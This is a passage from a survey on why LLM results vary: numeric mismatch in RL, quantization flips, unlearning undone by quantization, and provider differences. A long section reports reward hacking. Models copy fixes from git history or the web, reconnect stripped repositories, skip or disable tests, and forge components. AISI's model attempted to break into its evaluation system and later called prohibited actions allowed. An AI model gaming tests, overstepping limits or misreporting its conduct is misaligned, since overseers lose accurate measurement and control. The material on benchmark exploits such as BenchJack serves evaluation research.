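But some methods stabilize training without correcting numerical error. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) argues that stability comes from restricting how much each update changes the model, not from importance sampling. Lower learning rates also help, which fits this view. Methods such as clipping may also be needed to handle staleness, which would remain even if the engines produced identical results.

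### When exact agreement costs too much

Exact agreement requires slower kernels, and many developers deliberately generate answers in a less precise format to save time. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tested this by generating answers in FP8, an 8-bit format, and training in BF16. Their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

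With one update per batch, the best method was a simple policy gradient with importance sampling and each token's ratio capped at 5. Without importance sampling, training quickly collapsed. Routing replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve scores, contrary to Ma and colleagues' results. Zheng and colleagues point out that the earlier runs lasted at most 180 steps and did not use FP8.

Routing replay also has a drawback, because it trains the model with the recorded experts instead of those its router would now choose. *PR2* (2026) warns that reusing old routes can stop training from following changes in the router. Even so, Zheng and colleagues found that replay and clipping were both necessary for stability when they made several updates per batch. Once training was stable, runs with one update per batch and runs with several reached similar peak scores.

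Correcting for the mismatch can give nearly the same result as eliminating it. When VeXact's developers capped the token ratios and discarded answers whose total mismatch was too large, GRPO closely followed the run with identical numerics.

The choice of limits is important, because the same disagreement between engines affects some tokens much more than others. Yu and colleagues write the ratio for a token as

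$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the engines' log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. If $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 2.5 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 would therefore affect the uncertain token and leave the confident one alone, although the engines disagree equally about both.

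Yu and colleagues instead cap $k$ at $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, which limits $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 3.3 for every token with probability up to 0.995. They loosen the limit for more probable tokens because the cap would otherwise react to rounding error in the stored log-probabilities. On Qwen1.5-MoE, their method averaged 34.8 over three runs, compared with 32.5 for exact importance sampling, 31.4 for a fixed cap of 2, and 31.0 for no correction. A badly chosen correction can do more harm than the mismatch, since a fixed cap of 1.13 reduced the score to 8.9, far below the model's score of 28.9 before training.

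Qi and colleagues also object that all gradient corrections improve the model as the training engine computes it, but users get the model as the serving engine computes it. The best parameters for one engine may not be best for the other.

For most large runs, a correction may still be the only practical option. The VeXact paper suggests calibrating it by training a small model with identical numerics for generation and learning, then choosing the correction limits that make the faster, mismatched run behave most like the exact one.

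## Quantized and altered models served under the same name

Generating answers in FP8 is a form of quantization, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. Companies also quantize the weights (parameters) of finished models to save memory, and often serve the result under the original name. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 gigabytes in BF16 and about 17 in a popular 4-bit format.

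### One weight on a 4-bit grid

Four bits can represent 16 different values. A simple quantization method divides the weights into blocks and rounds each block to its own evenly spaced grid. With $N$ bits, a weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the spacing of the grid. If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, the 4-bit spacing is 0.01. A weight of 0.034 is 3.4 steps from zero, so the program stores the integer 3 and the model computes with 0.03. With 8 bits, the spacing is 0.000625 and the weight becomes 0.03375.

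Quantization errors, like other rounding errors, change the model's choice mainly when two answers are nearly tied. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats the total error as normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the best answer leads by a margin $m$, the probability of a change is $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 16% for a lead of one $\sigma$, 2.3% for two and 0.1% for three. Across 30 combinations of reward model (a model that scores answers) and quantization method, the lead was less than two $\sigma$ in 89% to 100% of the changed decisions.

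Quantization can change a model's answers without changing its average accuracy, because some answers go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) calls these changes "flips" and reports that wrong answers flip more easily than right ones, because a model's top choice leads the runner-up by a smaller margin when it is wrong. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantization flips 2% of the right answers and corrects 8% of the wrong ones, 16 answers change in each direction and accuracy stays at 80%.

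### Counting the flips

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured flips in two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list. These are the results for the larger model, with 27 billion parameters, on 31,275 questions:

| Format | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
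| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 264 | 126 | 104 | −0.07 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 520 | 241 | 208 | −0.11 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | −0.02 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | −0.65 |

Q4_K_M changed 3.2% of the answers with almost no effect on accuracy. Only NVFP4 caused a measurable loss.

Some of these flips came from the serving engine, which also differed between the quantized models and the original. Changing the engine alone flipped about 155 answers, so noise could account for much of the Q8_0 figure. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore also compared formats within one engine, on 2,400 questions. The two 8-bit formats flipped 25 and 39 answers, and the 4-bit formats 84 and 136. Restarting the NVFP4 server with identical settings flipped between 4 and 22 answers.

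They also found that the Transformers library chose among three implementations of one type of layer, depending on which packages it could import. The version they used did not report its choice, and switching implementations flipped 14 answers. All these figures come from two related models on one type of chip, so the amount of noise may be quite different for other models or chips.

Flipped answers matter more when the quantized model is a grader. *The Vulnerability Window* tests Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that picks the better of two answers. Quantizing it to 4 bits changed 6.4% of its decisions, while its accuracy rose by 0.07 points. A smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, changed 37.6% of its decisions. Two teams that name the same judge could therefore disagree about many individual answers.

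Some feared side effects of quantization have not appeared. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that quantization made small models more sensitive to the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, but by no more than their loss of accuracy would predict. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), 4-bit weights shifted the internal scores of a model that answers questions about images, but only 265 of 9,000 answers changed.

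### Forgotten text that came back

Quantization had a much larger effect on unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a trained model. Training a new model without that data would be more reliable but is usually too expensive, so developers fine-tune the existing model to make the unwanted text less probable. Most methods are also meant to preserve the model's other knowledge.

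*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods for making language models forget specific knowledge, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. With the four methods that protect other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but 83% once they were quantized to 4 bits.

The table shows the results of one of these methods on the books. The score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, where 100 is a perfect match.

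| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row is a control. Quantization did not help a model that had never seen the books, so the recovered text must still have been present in the "unlearned" model. Two more sophisticated 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, brought back about as much of the news articles as simple rounding did. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to be worse at predicting the unwanted text, seemed to survive quantization, but it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

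Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small weight changes, since unlearning methods use very low learning rates to avoid damaging the model. Suppose unlearning moves the weight in the earlier example from 0.034 to 0.033. On the 4-bit grid, both values round to 0.03, so the quantized weight is the same as it would be without unlearning. On the 8-bit grid, they round to 0.03375 and 0.033125, so most of the change survives. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.001 alters only about one 4-bit weight in ten.

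Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a complementary explanation. They find that unlearning works only in a narrow region around the final weights, so even small changes to them in many directions bring the text back. They report that models retain 13% of the knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 54% after it, both lower than Zhang and colleagues' figures. Their scores for the existing methods match Zhang and colleagues' to the decimal, so this is not an independent replication. The percentages differ partly because the baselines differ. A score of 75.6 is 76% of the original model's full-precision score but 89% of its 4-bit score, and Zhang and colleagues quote the 89%.

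Wang and colleagues' remedy simulates rounding during unlearning and updates only the layers most responsible for the unwanted text. With one unlearning method on the news articles, it lowered the 4-bit score from 33.8 to 22.2, close to the 20.8 of a model trained without the articles. The score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents another method whose unlearning survives 4-bit quantization on both the news and the books.

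Whether quantization brings back forgotten facts also depends on how developers apply it. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained a small add-on called an adapter to make a model forget facts about fictitious authors. When they used gradient ascent to make the model forget and then simulated rounding the adapter to 4 bits, accuracy on questions about those facts rose from 2.8% to 26.2%. But when they merged the adapter into the model and quantized the whole model to 4 bits with a standard library, the facts did not come back.

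Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit quantization is harmless, but their simulation probably broke the 8-bit models. They based the conclusion on those models answering none of the forgotten questions. However, one of their methods had failed to make the model forget, and that model's accuracy was 64% at full precision, 0% in 8 bits and 61% in 4 bits. An 8-bit copy should be closer to the original than a 4-bit copy. The problem also makes their simulated 4-bit results less convincing.

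The unlearning experiments show that quantization can undo a safety measure, at least when that measure depends on small weight changes. They don't test whether a quantized model refuses fewer harmful requests or is easier to manipulate. The flip counts don't show this either, because they come mostly from knowledge, reasoning and classification questions. A developer has to run the safety tests on the 4-bit model before claiming that it is as safe as the original.

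### The same weights from different companies

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so dozens of companies may offer the same model under one name. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The best and worst differed by 4.8 points overall and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025. Some of this gap may be noise. If the scores of 19 identical services each had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, we would expect the best to beat the worst by about 9 points.

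*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports larger accuracy gaps between providers, of tens of points on some of the harder tasks, although several providers were nearly equal on easy ones. Providers' prices did not predict their accuracy.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to find providers that run its models badly. The test sends 4,000 requests to each provider and checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's own service, and whether each tool call has a valid format. It scores the first check with F1, which combines the share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider also made.

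Because the model's output is random, even Moonshot's own service averaged an F1 of only 84% when compared with itself on the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, so Moonshot accepted anything above 80%. In November 2025, two providers fell below that, at 70% and 51%. Format errors were more common. Every tool call from Moonshot's service was valid, compared with about 72% at four other providers.

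Quantization was not necessarily the cause of those errors, since the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang did almost as badly, at 76% and 73%. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's investigation of the problem. At first, Kimi K2 made only 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main cause was how vLLM used the chat template. It discarded a setting that adds the marker opening the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the template printed as stray code, and it rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected format.

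Fixing the template problems raised the number of valid calls to 1,007 without changing the weights. The F1 was then 83.6%, about the same as when Moonshot's service was compared with itself. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks these by restricting which tokens the model can generate, and vLLM had no equivalent safeguard.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, describes an expanded verifier with six checks, including image questions, software tasks and long mathematics answers that can expose quantization errors. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings, such as temperature, explained many of the poor scores users reported. It also promised a public leaderboard of providers.

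### Testing which model is answering

Gao and colleagues introduced a more general approach called model equality testing. An auditor collects answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether answers are more similar within each set than between the two. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the auditor rejects the claim that both sets come from the same model.

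*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies this test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. The test rejected DeepSeek-Chat on nearly every reseller and benchmark, but did not reject Gemini-2.5-pro on AIME 2025 at any of the three. A reseller that passes may still be dishonest, because the test covers only the sampled questions, and a rejection may not mean fraud, because a different serving engine can also change the answers.

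A dishonest provider could also recognize an auditor's unusual prompts and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this by using ordinary prompts and requesting one answer to each. The auditor ranks that answer among several from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of ranks at one end suggests a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores the provider's answers directly with the trusted model and counts the improbable ones. It is calibrated on legitimate variations in sampling and serving so that harmless differences do not trigger an alarm.

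These audits can be cheap. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes one that collected one-word answers from 104 services for a total of $7.20. But outside auditors usually can't get a trusted copy of a closed model, so they have to use the developer's own service as the reference.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Even the developer's own product can change while the weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product. None affected the API, the service through which programs call the model directly.

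On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the program seem frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in the final answer.

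A study of "Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" that used the default settings could therefore have tested any of these configurations:

| Period in 2026 | Reasoning effort | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | None |
| 4–25 March | Medium | None |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Lost reasoning after an idle hour |
| 7–9 April | High | Lost reasoning after an idle hour |
| 10–15 April | High | None |
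| 16–19 April | High | Word limits |

An automated benchmark that never sits idle for an hour would not trigger the deletion bug, but it would still run with the lower effort and the word limits. Anthropic had tested the word limits for weeks without seeing a decline. When it later ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The deletion bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them, a display change, hid it in most sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code. InfoQ also quotes a user who objected that Anthropic had changed the instructions after publishing benchmark results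 obtained with older ones.

Products other than Claude Code also differ from their underlying models. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found this for several companies' models, but it found no reliable sign that different accounts on the same chatbot received better or worse versions.

### What a model's name leaves out

A study that names only "Kimi K2" or "Claude Opus 4.6" doesn't give readers enough information to repeat it. For an open-weight model, they also need the exact version of the weights, the number format, the serving engine, the chat template and the sampling settings. For a hosted model, they need the provider and the date, and for a product like Claude Code, its version and effort setting. Li, He and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that routes requests between providers, add in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*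 that the maximum input length can differ too.

How much these omissions matter depends on the claim. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) repeats part of its experiment with a second provider, which documented its models as BF16, where the first had listed lower-precision formats. With examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 0.255 to 0.409, partly because fewer of its answers were unreadable. Without examples, its score fell from 0.378 to 0.319. Adding examples therefore seemed to make Llama worse with the first provider but made it better with the second. A Qwen model's results hardly changed. The experiment can't show whether the provider or the number format was responsible, because both changed together. The paper's main conclusion held, because older classification methods still beat every language model by a wide margin.

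## Training environments and benchmarks that models exploited

Even when researchers specify a model precisely and run it correctly, its score can be misleading if the model passes the test without doing the task. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a fault in the task or the grader. It inflates benchmark scores, and during training it also changes the model, because reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earned the reward more likely.

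### How a shortcut becomes a habit

An RL environment is the task, tools and scoring code in which a model acts and earns reward. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it. Fifteen fail and earn 0, but in the other the model finds a copy of the solution on the disk, pastes it in and earns 1. The average reward is 1/16, so the training code raises the probability of the actions in the successful attempt with a weight of 0.94 and lowers the probability of those in each failed attempt with a weight of 0.06. Without the copy, all 16 rewards would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing, so on the hardest tasks the shortcut can be the only behavior that training reinforces.

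The habit of using a shortcut spreads slowly at first and then quickly. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt uses the shortcut, and suppose nothing else earns a reward, so the average reward is also $p$. If the model's only parameter is the log-odds of using the shortcut, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.1% and 250 times larger, 0.25, when $p$ is 50%. Once every attempt uses the shortcut, all rewards are equal and every attempt has zero weight in the update, so training does not move the model back towards honest work. A shortcut may also work on thousands of tasks, while fixing a particular bug helps with only one.

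OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini that exploited bugs in its training environments. The model had to complete partly written programs so that all their tests passed. During training, it discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all its environments. The hacking rate rose sharply twice, and fell each time only after engineers noticed the hack and fixed the bugs behind it by hand. One of OpenAI's examples of hacking is making the test program skip every test. Engineers could not detect the problem from the reward, because a successful hack received the same reward as a correct program. OpenAI found that a second model, GPT-4o, could flag hacks by reading the first model's reasoning and actions.

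### The fix was still in the repository

Many programming environments use real bugs that people have already fixed. The agent receives a description of the bug and the repository (the project's files and their history) as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests check the agent's repair. The benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, use this design.

A repository's Git history can reveal the answer to a coding task. Git stores a snapshot of the project, called a commit, at every saved change. To build a task, a developer usually copies the whole repository and resets it to the commit before the fix. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that this reset only moves a pointer. Later commits, including the fix, stay on the disk until a separate cleanup deletes them, even if no branch or tag refers to them.

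In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents were reading these later commits, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The benchmark's maintainers removed the commits from the official task files, but teams that had downloaded older copies still had the leak. One was the developer of IQuest-Coder-V1, which first reported a score of 81.4%. A rerun in the official environment gave 76.2%, according to aicybr's third-party review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the original correct answers had come from the commit history. Those answers made up about 20 points of the score, but the corrected score was only about 5 points lower, presumably because the model could solve most of those tasks without the leak.

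Removing the later commits from a repository doesn't always stop a model from retrieving them. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on repositories from which Alibaba's Qwen team had removed the later commits, the branches and tags, and the links to GitHub, which hosts the originals. Later in training, as the model became more capable, it learned to reconnect the repository to GitHub or download the history again. An environment can therefore pass an inspection early in a run and become exploitable later, even though its code hasn't changed.

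The Qwen team left network access on because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. It blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a tool for fetching it, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. The team then inspected attempts by hand and reported that the hacks had effectively disappeared. A rule that looks for particular words is easier to evade than a closed network, so this result depends on how thorough the inspection was.

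Answers can also remain outside the history. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), models copied the missing code from leftover build folders and duplicate source directories during both training and benchmark runs.

### Copied answers and lost points

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, measured the effect of these leaks on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max without seeing which had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model found the published fix or the corrected file on the web in 57% of attempts, and searched the repository's history for it in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and blocked the network, except for downloads from approved package sites, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

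The 14.1-point drop in the model's score is an estimate of how many tasks it could solve only by retrieving the fix. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, so a score of 87.1% means about 637 successes, and 63% of those, or about 401, were retrieved fixes. If the model had been unable to solve any of those 401 tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell by only 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had copied the answer.

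The drop is only an estimate, because some results would change between two runs anyway. A sealed environment may also block legitimate research, which would make the drop too large. It can't stop a model from remembering a fix it saw in training, and that would make the drop too small.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct count. It reports that a frontier model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. The other 114 amount to about 16 percentage points on 731 tasks, close to Cursor's result.

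Dan and colleagues also cite *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark published in September 2026. Blocking leaks there turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If that model attempted all 731 tasks, its pass rate fell by about 23 percentage points. The 15 new passes probably reflect ordinary variation between runs, since losing access to the answer should not help a model solve a task.

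Cursor has an interest in showing that public scores are unreliable, because it sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and prefers its own private benchmark. But it also reported that Composer's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, a larger drop than Opus's. The size of the gap also depends on Cursor's set-up. Its copies of the tasks predated the official fix for the history leak, and Jain found that instructing a model to keep working without stopping led to more hacking attempts.

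The leaks affected some models much more than others, which matters for comparisons. These are some of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test in several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Standard environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 |

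Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the standard environment but lost by 4.5 in the sealed one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from access to the answers. Jain gives no margins of error, so the reversal between Composer and Opus 4.6 is less certain than the shrinking gap between the two versions of Opus.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found far less cheating when it searched its old evaluation records in 2025. Hamin and Edelman report that at least 0.3% of its records for SWE-bench Verified contained a success due to cheating. In 0.1%, the model had looked up newer versions of the code, and in 0.2% it had disabled checks in the tests. The rate was also 0.3% for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where models found solutions online. The rate was 4.8% for an internal test in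 which models had to exploit a particular security flaw but sometimes crashed the server instead.

CAISI's figures are consistent with Cursor's. CAISI tested older models, and Jain's gap for the older Opus 4.6 was also below 1 point. CAISI's percentages are lower bounds, and they are shares of all records, not of successes. According to NIST, AI reviewers rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and the results include only cases that averaged at least 5. Evaluators also differ in what they allow. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a set-up with no network access and no later history, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from an open environment.

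### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

Researchers at UC Berkeley looked for faults that a model could exploit, whereas the faults described so far were found after a model had exploited them. The summary *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* reports that an early audit got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without solving any tasks. Wang and colleagues, also at Berkeley, then built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent studies a benchmark, lists its flaws and writes a program that exploits them. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

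BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks for programming, web browsing, computer use and other agent tasks. Its programs got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving anything. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one exploit to work on all of them. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight types:

| Type of flaw | Benchmarks where it enabled the main exploit |
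|---|---|
| The agent can alter the environment in which the grader runs | 4 |
| The grader relies on results that the agent can alter | 4 |
| The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
| The grader runs code that the agent supplies | 2 |
| The grader accepts loosely matching text | 1 |
| The scoring rules give full marks for something easier than the task | 1 |
| An AI grader obeys instructions hidden in an answer | 0 |
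| The agent has permissions it does not need | 0 |

The second column adds up to 14 because four benchmarks combined two flaws. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is, because one flaw that affects every task does more damage than dozens of small ones.

Published scores on a benchmark may be valid even if an exploit can earn a near-perfect score on it. BenchJack searched for the highest score possible without solving the tasks, whereas a model in an ordinary test may never try to cheat. To show that a particular score is inflated, a researcher has to examine what the model did or rerun the model in a repaired environment.

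### Closing the loopholes

Repairing a benchmark once is often not enough. Wang and colleagues had a second agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack usually found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, up to three rounds of patching reduced that share to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though BenchJack may have missed some exploits. Several of the other benchmarks ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, which a small patch can't change.

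Xiaomi's team used a similar loop on the training environments for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). A "hack agent" repeatedly searched for leaks, and the team closed them, until the agent found no more. The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in training. During training, an AI grader also reduced the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. By the team's count, these hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run, though 2% of a batch of about 25,000 attempts would still be 500. Any hack the grader missed would have earned the full reward.

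For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues made two structural changes. While the agent works, its environment can connect only to the server that runs the model. When the agent finishes, the harness copies its changes into a fresh environment and grades them there, so anything the agent altered elsewhere does not affect the grade.

The fresh environment was necessary because closing the network led to a different kind of hack. Some agents that could not download a software component forged one outside the files they were supposed to change. These attempts passed in the agent's own environment but failed in the fresh one. A forgery inside the submitted changes could still pass, so Dan and colleagues check for that separately.

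Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks under these conditions. That score isn't comparable with the 73.0% for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's sealed environment, because Dan and colleagues had also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, many of which had faults that could cause a correct solution to fail.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring code. Simple changes to the environment reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes did not lower the models' success on the tasks.

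### What an exploit reveals about the model

When a model exploits a test, its score may overstate what it can do. The exploit may also indicate what the model tends to do when a shortcut is available, but that conclusion needs different evidence.

CAISI counts an unintended solution as cheating because the score no longer measures the intended skill. This applies even if the instructions did not forbid the solution and the model had no indication that it was wrong. NIST notes that loopholes also make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

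For a claim about dispositions, it matters a great deal what the model had been told. A programmer who looks up an existing fix is usually doing the job well. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested how much of the behaviour comes from unclear rules. They ran three open-weight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, with and without an instruction to build the solution independently. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each attempt involved a shortcut. These are the results:

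| Model | Attempts with a shortcut: usual instructions, with instruction added | Score: usual instructions, network blocked, instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7%, 14.2% | 80.6, 71.2, 73.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7%, 9.8% | 87.7, 75.1, 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1%, 13.8% | 89.6, 76.9, 76.9 |

The network was open except where marked as blocked in the table. Adding the instruction lowered the scores about as much as blocking the network. For Qwen, 72.1% of all attempts had succeeded with the help of a shortcut, but the score fell by only 12.7 points. Cursor's audit showed the same pattern.

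The models mostly stopped taking these shortcuts once they were told the rule, so most of the shortcuts are weak evidence that the models would knowingly break it. The remaining 10% to 14% could be more serious, but that figure is uncertain because human reviewers disagreed with the AI judges on 11% to 23% of a sample of Qwen's attempts with the added instruction, which is about as large as the remaining rate.

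A failed exploit can be evidence of a model's disposition to take shortcuts, even if it doesn't affect the score. Ludwig and colleagues also tested the models on DeepSWE, whose tasks had no published fixes to copy. With the usual instructions and an open network, the models still tried shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of attempts, but succeeded by using them in fewer than 8%. Adding the instruction changed the scores by less than 6 points, and some scores rose.

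Gui went further and removed every known route to the answer. The test used 20 difficult tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, and the models had no network access, no later commits and no permission to change files. Eight models still searched for the answer, first in the project's history, then in Git's internal storage and finally across the whole disk. At least one model searched on 18 of the 20 tasks. Gui uses a broad definition that counts some listings of installed software as searches, but many of the models' written thoughts were explicit about looking for the answer. One model wrote that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the copied repository.

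Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Gui flagged it on only one task, where the flagged action was ordinary engineering, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Cursor found that the same model retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. The two studies used different instructions, tools and tasks, and Cursor's environment gave the model a working network connection. Either result alone would be misleading, because the model's behaviour depends on the situation.

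Exploitation also varies with task difficulty. Gui found that exploit attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks, and in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A rate of zero on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't exploit hard ones.

The evidence about models' dispositions is stronger when the rules are explicit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking challenges with a defined scope and a list of prohibited actions. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model tested sometimes went outside the scope or broke a rule. When asked afterwards, models said their actions were wrong less than half the time and often described them as allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. More capable models did not consistently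 cheat more or less, whereas in Jain's results newer Claude models had larger gaps. AISI infers that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on its capability.

In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible, so the result was useless as a measure of hacking skill. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. This is evidence of what the model would do under those conditions, but an impossible task puts unusual pressure on a model and can't show how often it would behave this way in ordinary work.

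Gui believes that models learned to search for answers in leaky training environments. This would fit the way reinforcement learning rewards shortcuts, but Gui did not examine how any of the models were trained. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers some support by comparing two related models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extensive reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of leaky environments.

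Cleaner environments may not be enough to stop models from searching for leaked answers. Xiaomi reported fewer than 2% confirmed hacks in training MiMo-V2.6-Flash, but the model still searched for leaked answers on four of Gui's ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Xiaomi counted hacks that the grader had confirmed, while Gui counted all attempts, including failed ones. A model that searches, finds nothing and then solves the task honestly earns the full reward, so training reinforces the search along with the solution. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one in leaky environments and one in sealed ones, and compare how often each searches for leaked answers in new tasks.

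## Faults in evaluation harnesses, including safety tests

A benchmark score can also be wrong when the model does the task honestly. The harness may stop a program that would have worked, or the grader may reject a correct answer. These faults usually lower scores, whereas exploits raise them. In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

### Tasks that ran out of memory

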